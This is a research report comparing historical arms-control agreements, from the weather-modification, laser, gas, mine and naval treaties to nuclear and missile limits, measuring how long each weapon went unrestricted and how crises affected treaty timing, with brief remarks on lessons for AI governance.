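The United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to wash out supply routes, and it remains the only state known to have used weather as a weapon on any scale. It renounced the practice in 1972, and the Senate called for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1975, and the rest of the negotiation was fairly easy as a result. The resulting Environmental Modification Convention bans the hostile use of techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects".

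Scharre and Lamberth date this convention to 1976 in their table and to 1977 in their text. The UN General Assembly approved it in December 1976, but states first signed it in May 1977, so the lag is ten years. They code it as a success, and no army has since adopted such methods. But the promise was easy to keep, because rainmaking had done little for the American war effort and it is legally debatable whether it would have crossed the treaty's threshold.

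Blinding lasers are a more instructive success because many armies could have built them. Soldiers already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and building one that burns the retina requires no great technical advance. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments treated the subject as science fiction. The ICRC spent the following years gathering evidence from experts, and in 1994 it published a pamphlet that compared the lasers to the gas that blinded soldiers in 1918.

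Then, in early 1995, two laser weapons suitable for use against people appeared on the market, and ministries could no longer treat the problem as remote. Human Rights Watch lobbied in Washington, where the Defense Department dropped its opposition and cancelled its own research programme shortly before the next round of talks. In October 1995, states adopted the ban as a fourth protocol to the convention on especially injurious conventional weapons. States adopt such protocols rather than sign them, so the lag is measured to the adoption date. No army has openly fielded a weapon of the banned kind, and the entry is "preventive, 1995". The ban came in the short period when the weapon was real enough for governments to take seriously but no army yet relied on it.

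The drafters also closed the gap that had weakened the gas declaration. Their protocol bans lasers designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so adding a second purpose does not make the weapon legal. But the ban is very narrow. Armies kept their rangefinders, guidance systems and lasers for destroying equipment, and accidental blinding by any of these is not a violation. Generals in 1915, by contrast, believed that nothing could replace gas if they gave it up.

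Scholars disagree about how much armies gave up by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth think that blinding an enemy would clearly have military value, and they find the ban strange, since killing him is legal and causes more suffering. Other scholars explain the ban partly by a shared view that the weapon would be of limited use. A soldier with a clear line of sight to an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. The American cancellation also supports the second view, because the Pentagon dropped the programme before any treaty required it to.

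The main military powers have joined the laser ban, though the United States did so only in 2009. The ban has held for 31 years, about twice as long as the gas declaration had lasted when the First World War began. That record is encouraging, but the gas declaration had also held until August 1914. It failed when commanders in a desperate war believed that gas might win it, and the laser ban has not yet faced that situation.

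### Gas and germs after the First World War

After France left the 1922 gas treaty unratified, governments reused much of its wording in the Geneva Protocol. AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol* dates the agreement to 17 June 1925 and its entry into force to 8 February 1928. The protocol banned gas however an army delivered it, which dealt with the argument about canisters. Counting from 1914, the lag was 11 years, and by then every major army had gas or could soon make it. Governments still had good reason to sign, because the public detested gas and most soldiers had concluded that it made a war more miserable without deciding it. Some disagreed, including General Amos Fries, the head of the American chemical warfare service, who called gas as sportsmanlike as the machine gun. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

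Many states reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, so the protocol worked in practice as a ban on striking first. It was weakest when the opponent could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. Iraq and Iran both used it in the 1980s. States agreed to ban possession in 1993, only after the Soviet Union and the United States had become willing to let inspectors into chemical plants. Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined that ban.

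Germ weapons entered the 1925 protocol at Poland's suggestion, almost as an afterthought. German agents had infected horses and mules with anthrax and glanders during the First World War, so the ban on their use lagged the first attacks by ten years. If only attacks on people count, the first were Japan's operations in China around 1940, about 15 years after the ban. The number of countries that had germ weapons in 1925 is unknown but was certainly small.

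In 1972, states banned possession of germ weapons, 21 years before they did the same for chemical weapons. The 1925 protocol had covered both, but negotiators later separated them because armies cared less about germs, which act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969 after concluding that such weapons had little tactical use. With less at stake, governments accepted a treaty without inspection. The Soviet Union signed it while building a new and much larger secret programme, which ran into the 1990s. An attempt to add verification failed in 2001, and Wan and colleagues blame major powers that are now also resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The germ weapons ban came sooner partly because it demanded less proof of compliance, so a short lag can mean that governments left out verification.

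### Battleships and submarines

HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, and other navies began building similar ships at once. The British government hoped the Hague conference of 1907 would limit navies and so save it money, but the conference did not agree on a limit. The Washington Naval Treaty finally set limits in February 1922, 16 years after the launch, when about eleven states had ships of this kind.

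Only Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy had to agree, because they owned nearly all the tonnage in large warships. Germany, the rival that had driven the naval race before 1914, had lost its fleet and was bound by the limits of the Versailles treaty. The five accepted equal tonnage for Britain and the United States, three-fifths of that for Japan, and about a third each for France and Italy. They also capped the size of guns. Each government wanted to avoid an expensive race that would have left it no better placed than before, and humanitarian feeling played no part. A battleship takes years to build in a yard that foreign attachés can watch, so the parties could check compliance without inspectors.

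The caps left out smaller ships, and a 1927 conference failed to add them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan had long resented its ratio. It walked out of the 1935 talks and announced that it would let the treaties lapse at the end of 1936, after 14 years of limits.

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, which draws on these naval treaties, Dodge (2026) argues that adversaries of the United States ignore agreements as soon as they become inconvenient. Japan's departure only partly supports her claim, and it was a much milder failure than the secret Soviet germ programme. Japan's government did put its ambitions ahead of the agreement, but it left openly and on the date the treaty allowed, which gave the other navies time to respond.

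States missed a chance to ban submarines. Russia proposed a ban in 1899, when navies still thought of submarines as short-range boats for coastal defence. A Belgian delegate recalled in 1907 that most powers had seemed ready to accept it if everyone did. Not everyone did, and small navies had a particular reason to refuse, since submarines offered them protection from large fleets they could not afford to match. By the time Britain proposed another ban at Washington, German submarines had inflicted heavy losses on its merchant fleet. France and others replied that the fault lay in how Germany had used the weapon.

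Governments therefore regulated how submarines were used. The London treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, which Germany also joined, required submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them and to bring the crews to safety. The treaty came 66 years after the Confederate navy sank a ship with a submarine in 1864, and about 30 years after the first modern submarines appeared around 1900. By 1930, more than a dozen navies had submarines.

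Almost every state that mattered had accepted the rules on submarine warfare, but they still failed within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1939. Scharre and Lamberth explain why compliance was hard. A submarine is safe only while hidden, and it has no room for a freighter's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships and, in the First World War, told their captains to fire on or ram submarines. Even an unarmed ship could call in a destroyer by radio. Germany began both wars with orders to follow the rules and abandoned them each time. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The negotiators of the 1930s had the full record of 1914–18, so they cannot have failed for lack of experience. They applied a rule for surface warships to submarines, which could not obey it and remain useful.

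### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

Anti-personnel mines have the longest lag of the eleven cases. Confederate troops buried shells with pressure fuses in Virginia roads in 1862, and armies laid millions of mass-produced mines in the Second World War. The first limit came with the 1980 convention on especially injurious conventional weapons. Delegates agreed on the text in October 1980, and it opened for signature in April 1981, by which time most armies had mines. The lag to that opening is 119 years from 1862, or 42 years from the start of the war in 1939.

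That first limit regulated where and how armies could lay mines. Near towns, they had to mark or fence minefields unless a military target was close by. If they scattered mines from aircraft or by artillery, they had to record the location or fit the mines with a device to switch them off. Many forces ignored these rules, and some laid mines specifically to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries.

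Private groups, rather than governments, then began the push for a ban. An American veterans' foundation and Medico, a German aid organisation, agreed on a joint campaign in 1991, and six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines the next year. They first worked through the 1980 convention, whose rules can change only if every member agrees. At its review conference in 1995 just 14 states favoured a ban, and the amended rules of 1996 still permitted the mines. Canada invited the willing states to Ottawa that October, and 75 came. At the end of the meeting, Canada challenged them to return within a year to conclude a treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed a ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading anti-personnel mines.

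States were able to agree on the treaty because they worked outside the consensus rule, and the end of the Cold War meant they gave up little by signing it. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many signatories felt they were giving up weapons they were not using anyway. States have since destroyed or retired over 53 million mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has laid mines widely in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave, because giving up mines now looked like a bigger sacrifice than it had in 1997.

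Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. German aircraft had dropped early types from about 1940, and dozens of states had them by the 2000s. Some bomblets fail to explode and go on killing for decades. In the Kosovo campaign NATO aircraft dropped some 380,000, so even a failure rate of 5 percent would have left 19,000 live ones behind. Wan and colleagues name four features that set the talks, known as the Oslo process, apart from those under the 1980 convention:

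- States committed themselves to the goal before negotiating.
- They set a deadline of two years.
- They could vote, so no single state had a veto.
- Campaign groups took part alongside governments.

In December 2008, 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo. Wan and colleagues cite 111 signatories, which must include states that joined later.

The convention bans cluster munitions "under any circumstances", but its definition excludes several kinds. A shell with fewer than ten heavy bomblets remains legal if each bomblet detects and attacks a single target and has both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature. Australia secured this exception to keep an anti-tank shell. Scharre and Lamberth think the simple headline makes the ban stronger, since "no cluster munitions" is easier to defend in public than "some". They report that no member had used the weapon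 as of 2022 and that 29 countries had destroyed all their stocks. The United States, Russia and China did not join this convention either. Russia and Ukraine, which is also not a member, have both used cluster munitions in their war. Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

Dating the mine and cluster bomb bans by signature is a little misleading. In 1997 and 2008, enough willing governments found a procedure that the unwilling could not block. Neither weapon is yet covered by a ban that includes the largest military powers, so the lags for such a ban are censored, at no less than 164 and 86 years by 2026. The battleship treaty needed the consent of the main possessors because limiting only four of the five navies would have been pointless. The mine and cluster bomb treaties could start without the main possessors because each country that gives up its stock spares some civilians, whatever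 the United States or Russia does.

### The eleven cases in one table

Early and late limits had equally mixed outcomes. Of the five early limits, three held, one collapsed and one expired. In the table, figures in parentheses use the alternative starting date. Possessor counts are for the year of the first binding limit, and all except the zeros and ones are estimates.

| Weapon | First fielding or use | Possessors at signature | First binding limit | Lag in years | Strongest later ban | Main possessors joined | Held |
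|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited early** | | | | | | | |
| Expanding bullets | About 1897 | 1 main user | 1899, use | 2 | None on possession | Britain in 1907; United States never | Largely |
| Bombs from the air | 1911, aeroplane (1849, balloon) | 0 with aeroplanes | 1899, use, for five years | −12 (50) | 1977, rules on targets | Most in 1899, without Britain; few in 1907 | Expired in 1905 |
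| Gas shells | 1914 | 0 | 1899, use | −15 | 1993, possession | Yes, except United States | No |
| Hostile weather and environmental change | 1967 | 1 known | 1977, use | 10 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | None openly fielded | 0 | 1995, use | Preventive | None on possession | Yes | Yes, so far |
| **Limited late** | | | | | | | |
| Gas by any means | 1914 | Every major army, or nearly | 1925, use | 11 | 1993, possession (lag 79) | Yes; United States in 1975 | Largely |
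| Biological weapons | 1915, sabotage (about 1940) | Few; programmes secret | 1925, use | 10 (−15) | 1972, possession (lag 57) | Yes; United States in 1975 | Partly; large Soviet breach |
| Dreadnought battleships | 1906 | About 11 | 1922, numbers and size | 16 | 1930, caps on more ship types | Yes, the five largest navies | For 14 years |
| Submarines against merchant ships | 1864 (about 1900) | More than 12 | 1930, use | 66 (30) | 1936, same rules, more states | Yes | No |
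| Anti-personnel mines | 1862 (1939) | Most armies | 1980 convention, signed from 1981, use | 119 (42) | 1997, possession (lag 135) | 1980 yes; 1997 no | 1980 no; 1997 mostly, among members |
| Cluster munitions | About 1940 | Dozens | 2008, possession | 68 | None beyond 2008 | No | Among members |

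## Case histories: nuclear weapons, missiles and space

States have signed more agreements on nuclear weapons than on any other weapon, and the lag for each depends on the starting date. The first limits on long-range missiles came 27 years after the first bomb but 13 years after the first intercontinental missile. Counting from the first bomb shows how long governments lived with the technology before they limited some part of it. Counting from the arrival of the particular missile or defence gives a figure closer to the lag measured for gas or battleships.

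The agreements also varied widely in how much their signers gave up. Some kept nuclear weapons out of places where nobody had put them, and some made it harder for other states to get the bomb. Only a few limited the signers' own arsenals.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the bomb was less than a year old and only the United States had it, governments were trying to agree on international control. They failed, which suggests that having few possessors is not enough to make agreement easy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the attempt and the reasons it failed in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

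A group of American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drew up the first detailed plan that spring. They thought inspection alone would not stop a state from building a bomb in secret, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread those plants among many countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the plan collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

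President Truman chose a financier, Bernard Baruch, to present the scheme to the United Nations. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes enforcement as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe list others, including one that was probably more damaging, which was to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium resources before the United States had given up anything. The American government could have taken the information and gone no further with the plan.

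The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. Neither side compromised, and on 31 December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

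Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Stalin had committed in August 1945 to building a bomb, and he distrusted foreign inspectors. American support was weak too, because the bomb made up for the small size of the American army in Europe and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. But two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was about right.

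Critics at the time saw that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten it with war whether or not it had a veto. Even so, the quarrel over the veto took up much of the debate.

Counting only one possessor was therefore misleading, because the agreement also needed the consent of a state that was building the bomb and had no reason to accept terms that left it behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers draw a similar lesson for AI: rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The superpowers did not limit their own missiles until 1972, when they were roughly equal. But the Baruch Plan is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

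### Places nobody had armed

The first binding limit on nuclear weapons was the 1959 treaty that demilitarised Antarctica. No army had nuclear weapons there, so the treaty did not require anyone to remove any. By then three states had the bomb, and the total number of bombs had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000.

Agreements covering outer space and the seabed followed in January 1967 and February 1971, when five states had nuclear weapons. All three agreements were preventive, because no state is known to have stationed nuclear weapons in any of these places before or since.

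Preventive agreements can still take a long time. *Outer Space Treaty*, from the Federation of American Scientists, dates the first American proposal to early 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite. The United States wanted international checks on the testing of space objects, but the Soviet Union was testing its first intercontinental missile and would have had to open those tests to foreigners. Ten years later, governments signed a much narrower text that did not cover their missile programmes.

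The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains that the treaty bars its parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the moon, and from building military bases or testing weapons on the moon. It still allows conventional weapons in orbit, and nuclear missiles may cross space on the way to their targets. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* describes the agreement as modelled on the Antarctic Treaty. The Outer Space Treaty entered into force in October 1967, less than nine months after it was signed.

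The seabed was harder because governments disagreed about how far a coastal state's waters reached. *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, on the Atomic Archive website, describes a compromise in which the ban starts 12 miles from the coast and parties may observe each other's activities beyond that line. According to FAS, the negotiators also added a disclaimer so that the treaty would not favour either side in disputes over the law of the sea. The superpowers gave up very little, since they could still carry nuclear missiles in submarines, which are harder to find than a fixed launcher on the sea floor.

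These treaties have held for more than half a century, but they are weak evidence that states will give up a weapon they want. They do show that rivals in an arms race can agree to keep weapons out of a place, as long as their main forces are unaffected.

### Keeping the bomb from others

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. The bomb was 18 years old by then, and France had become the fourth country to have it. Neither France nor China, which tested its first bomb the next year, ever joined the treaty.

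The ban did reduce radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public since the American Bravo test of 1954. It restricted the signers less than it seemed to, because they could go on testing underground. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty might even increase his country's lead, since its scientists were better at underground tests. The ban would be a much bigger obstacle for a state building its first bomb.

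One such state was West Germany. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) draws on recent historical work to argue that the Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany and put pressure on Berlin partly for that reason. Kennedy could not easily force an ally to renounce the bomb. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, readier to settle, the test ban offered an indirect way to do so. Under the settlement, West Germany would have trouble developing a bomb, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone, and American troops would stay in Germany.

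China's nuclear test in October 1964 made the problem more urgent. The CIA had described China as close to "bare subsistence", so if China could build a bomb, many other countries could too. American officials worried that India would be next, and that the Germans would not go without nuclear weapons for long if poorer countries built them.

The superpowers still had to settle an argument about NATO. The Soviet Union objected to an American proposal for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allied countries, which would have given West Germany a share in nuclear operations. New evidence about India's intentions persuaded both sides to compromise in the second half of 1966. The United States dropped the fleet plan and gave West Germany a permanent seat on a NATO planning group. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on wording that would have banned existing arrangements for allied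 crews to deliver American bombs in wartime.

States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when five countries had declared that they had the bomb. McNamara had earlier named eight countries that might soon build one, including China, which was among the five by 1968. Adding the other seven gives twelve capable states, so the adoption share was five of twelve, or 42 percent. This is a rough estimate, since the list was only one official's forecast.

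Of the other seven countries on the list, West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden joined the treaty and never built a bomb. India, Israel and South Africa stayed out and built one, although South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined. Membership did separate the two groups, but this does not prove that the treaty stopped anyone, because a government that wanted the bomb could refuse to sign.

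The states that already had nuclear weapons accepted few duties in return. They promised to pursue disarmament but set no target or date. Cameron thinks most other states accepted this because they valued the assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb either. The treaty entered into force in March 1970. West Germany ratified it in 1975, and France and China stayed out until 1992.

### Limits on the superpowers' own missiles

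The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their own nuclear forces on 26 May 1972, when they signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the United States in 1967 proposed limiting only missile defences, but the Soviet Union wanted to limit offensive missiles as well. Serious talks on both began in 1969, according to KAS, a German political foundation.

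The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The reasoning was that a country with a working missile defense might feel safe enough to strike first, while its rival would build more missiles to get through it. If both stayed exposed to retaliation, neither would gain by attacking.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 came between zero and about four years after the first deployment, depending on when one counts the Soviet system around Moscow as fielded. The Soviet Union was only then bringing that system into service, and the United States was still building its own, which it soon closed as a waste of money. Giving up a nationwide defence was easier because neither side had one.

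The other agreement was a five-year freeze on launchers for intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Intercontinental missiles had been in service for 13 years, and only the two signers had them. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2021) lists 1,054 American launchers on land and 1,618 Soviet ones. Neither side had to dismantle anything. The unequal totals angered Congress, which required equal limits in every later agreement.

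The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Such missiles dated from the mid-1950s, so the lag is about 30 years, or 11 if counted from the Soviet SS-20, which prompted the talks. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846, and both accepted foreign inspectors at their bases.

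Both sides regarded these missiles as modern and effective, so the treaty is an exception to the pattern of states giving up weapons of little use to them. It was possible partly because Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. It also left both countries with thousands of longer-range weapons and allowed them to reuse the warheads from the missiles they destroyed.

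The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991, 46 years after the first bomb. Each side could keep 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, though the counting rules for bombers allowed a few thousand more in practice. When the Soviet Union broke up five months later, about 30 percent of the weapons covered by the treaty were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three agreed to give them up, but Ukraine held out for security assurances until November 1994, and START entered into force only that December. The number of countries with nuclear weapons on their soil can jump even after a treaty is signed.

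### Multiple warheads

The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads. In 1970 the United States had deployed Minuteman III, a missile with three warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union deployed similar missiles about five years later. Both sides could then multiply their warheads without breaking the freeze.

During the 1970 talks, both governments had offered to ban these weapons, but each on terms the other would not accept. The American proposal required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but not testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up.

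A ban on missiles with several warheads would have been easiest to verify before the missiles had been successfully tested. A military has to test such a missile in flight before trusting it, and foreign radars can detect the warheads separating, so a ban on these tests would have needed no inspectors. After the tests succeeded, satellites could still count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. A reliable limit then required inspection on the ground, which the Soviet Union did not accept until the late 1980s.

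The later START treaty allowed each side 1,540 warheads on its heaviest land-based missiles, which meant cutting the Soviet force by half. The Soviet Union must therefore have had about 3,080 of these warheads, carried ten per missile on 308 launchers. That was almost three warheads for each of the 1,054 land-based launchers the United States had in 1972, and American critics feared that a surprise attack could destroy all of those launchers. The United States had started this competition about five years ahead but ended up more worried about it than the Soviet Union, whose larger missiles could carry more warheads.

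In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the two governments agreed to cap the number of launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and to allow no more than ten warheads on a new type of land-based missile. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never entered into force. Under the coding rules, START is therefore the first binding limit, with a lag of 21 years.

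A ban on land-based multiple-warhead missiles came even closer to taking effect. The United States and Russia signed one, START II, in January 1993, and both legislatures eventually approved it. But the Russian parliament made its approval conditional on the ABM Treaty, and Russia abandoned START II in June 2002 when the United States left that treaty. No ban was in force by 2026, when the lag had reached 56 years.

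An earlier start might not have produced a ban either. Cameron shows that American presidents kept modernising their nuclear forces throughout the talks, partly to reassure allies and partly to win over sceptics at home. A president who gave up multiple warheads in 1970 would have lost the main American advantage while the Soviet Union was catching up in launchers. The case supports only the narrower conclusion that a ban needing no inspectors was technically possible for a few years.

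### How long each kind of limit took

After the first nuclear bomb, states took 14 to 26 years to agree to keep weapons out of places that had none, 18 to 23 years to restrict nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons, and 27 to 46 years to limit the superpowers' own forces. These ranges are less informative than they look because every lag is measured from the same date, so a later agreement has a longer lag whatever the reason for the delay.

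The particular systems varied more in age when treaties limited them. Missile defences were about zero to four years old, intercontinental missiles 13, multiple warheads 21 and intermediate-range missiles about 30. The lag was shortest for missile defences, which the signers had barely begun to field. The 1987 and 1991 treaties took longer, but they required both sides to destroy launchers or missiles and admit inspectors, which the 1972 freeze did not. The Cold War was also ending, so age alone doesn't explain the difference.

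The number of countries possessing the weapons hardly varied across the superpower talks. Only two governments negotiated each treaty, which made agreement possible, but they still took three to nine years to finish.

### How the limits on arsenals ended

The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty and left six months later, as *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. The treaty had lasted 30 years. American officials no longer worried only about Russia. North Korea had tested a three-stage missile in 1998, and the treaty did not allow the defence that officials wanted against small arsenals.

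The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building and deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation. Russia had objected to the treaty before that dispute. In 2005 its defence minister complained that China, Pakistan and others were free to build missiles forbidden to Russia, according to Eric Edelman's *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), a brief for the defence think tank CSBA. The United States and Russia invited other states to join the treaty in 2007, but none did.

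Edelman blames the collapse on the spread of missiles, worsening relations, Russian violations and China's growing arsenal. He served in the administration that left the ABM Treaty, and he gives less weight to that decision than a Russian author might. But his point about the spread of missiles fits both the ABM and INF treaties. After states outside the treaties acquired missiles, the ABM Treaty became less attractive to the United States, and the INF Treaty became less attractive to Russia.

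New START, signed in April 2010, was the last treaty to cap the US and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it in February 2021, two days before it was due to lapse, and it expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

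Those six months brought no treaty. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the old limits, while the United States wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

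On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement, but noted that Xi Jinping left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before China negotiates. Donald Trump said China had asked for an American cut of 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. The leaders set no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said the statement would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

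Every treaty that limited the superpowers' own missiles or missile defences has ended, while those on Antarctica, space, the seabed, nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons remain in force. One likely reason is that the surviving treaties require less of the nuclear powers. Another is that a treaty between two states ends when one leaves, but a treaty with many members can survive a departure, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when North Korea left. It is impossible to tell from the record how much each reason matters, because the more demanding treaties were nearly all between two states.

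Even at its best, the system had long gaps. The 1972 freeze expired in 1977. Both sides agreed to keep observing it, but no binding limit on long-range offensive missiles was in force again until December 1994. Such limits have applied for about 36 of the 67 years since the first intercontinental missiles entered service.

This table has the same columns as the table for other weapons. For places where nobody had put weapons, the figure in parentheses is the age of the atomic bomb when the agreement was signed. For all other entries, parentheses in the lag column give the lag from an alternative starting date.

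| Weapon or activity | First fielding or use | Possessors at signature | First binding limit | Lag in years | Strongest later ban | Main possessors joined | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Places nobody had armed** | | | | | | | |
| Nuclear weapons in Antarctica | None | 0 there; 3 with the bomb | 1959, deployment | Preventive (14) | None | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the moon | None known | 0 there; 5 with the bomb | 1967, deployment | Preventive (22) | None | Yes | Yes, as far as known |
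| Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed | None known | 0 there; 5 with the bomb | 1971, deployment | Preventive (26) | None | Yes, except France | Yes, as far as known |
| **Others' acquisition** | | | | | | | |
| Nuclear tests above ground and under water | 1945 | 4 | 1963, testing | 18 | None in force; 1996 ban on all tests never took effect | Three of four; France and China never | Yes, among members |
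| Spread of nuclear weapons worldwide | 1945 | 5 declared | 1968, spread | 23 | 2017, possession (lag 72), without any nuclear state | Three in 1968; France and China in 1992 | Largely; nine states have the bomb today |
| **The signers' own arsenals** | | | | | | | |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1959 | 2 | 1972, numbers | 13 | 2010, lower numbers (lag 51) | Yes | Largely, while in force; no limit since February 2026 |
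| Missile defences | About 1968 to 1972 | 1, with a second under construction | 1972, numbers and deployment | About 0 to 4 | 1974, one site each | Yes | For 30 years, with a Soviet breach |
| Intermediate-range ground-launched missiles | Mid-1950s (SS-20: 1976) | At least 4 | 1987, possession | About 30 (11) | None | The two superpowers only | Until Russia's breach; ended 2019 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles | 1970 | About 3 | 1991, numbers of warheads | 21 | None in force; 1993 ban never took effect | The two superpowers only | Largely, while in force; no limit since February 2026 |

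## What crises did to the timing

Many people who study arms control believe that governments limit a weapon only after it has frightened them. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the Cuban missile crisis gave both superpowers their first impetus to pursue real nuclear arms control. In *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) concludes from interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts that a treaty needs urgency, which comes from a horrific use of the weapon or the threat of imminent disaster. If this is right, the likelihood of a binding AI agreement depends largely on the likelihood of an AI disaster or the imminent threat of one.

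A shock can start talks on a subject nobody was negotiating, or it can push governments to finish an agreement their diplomats had worked on for years. The two are easy to confuse afterward, so each case below requires checking what governments were already discussing when the shock came.

### From shock to signature

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. American scientists expected a yield of eight megatons and got about 15, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and to people on a nearby atoll. Later that year the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" in testing, according to the US Air Force's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Negotiations*. In May 1955 the Soviet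 Union included a test ban in a disarmament plan.

Governments had not been negotiating about tests before Bravo, so this shock probably did put a new subject on the agenda. But formal talks opened only in October 1958, and the three powers signed a treaty in August 1963, nine years and five months after the explosion.

By the time of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the test ban talks were four years old and stuck on inspection. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes a September 1961 offer by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to ban tests in the atmosphere alone, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet Union refused. In July 1963, nine months after the crisis, Khrushchev himself proposed a very similar ban, which also covered space and tests under water, and negotiators finished the text in ten days.

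An offer of a limited test ban failed before the Cuban missile crisis, and a similar one succeeded after it. This is about the best evidence in the record that a crisis hastened a treaty, but it isn't conclusive. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so by 1963 the superpowers may have had less to lose by stopping. American officials had also prepared. Buchleiter points out in *Crises as Catalysts* that Kennedy created an arms control agency a year before the crisis, and that its staff had helped work out a limited ban that needed no on-site inspection.

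The hotline between Washington and Moscow came even faster, on 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis ended. This idea, too, had been raised earlier without success, as early as 1958, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. FAS lists proposals from 1954 and 1961 for reducing the risk of surprise attack or accidental war, and KAS's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* notes that the draft disarmament treaties of early 1962 included such measures. The White House (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step forward". The hotline limited no weapon, so it does not count as a restraint agreement here.

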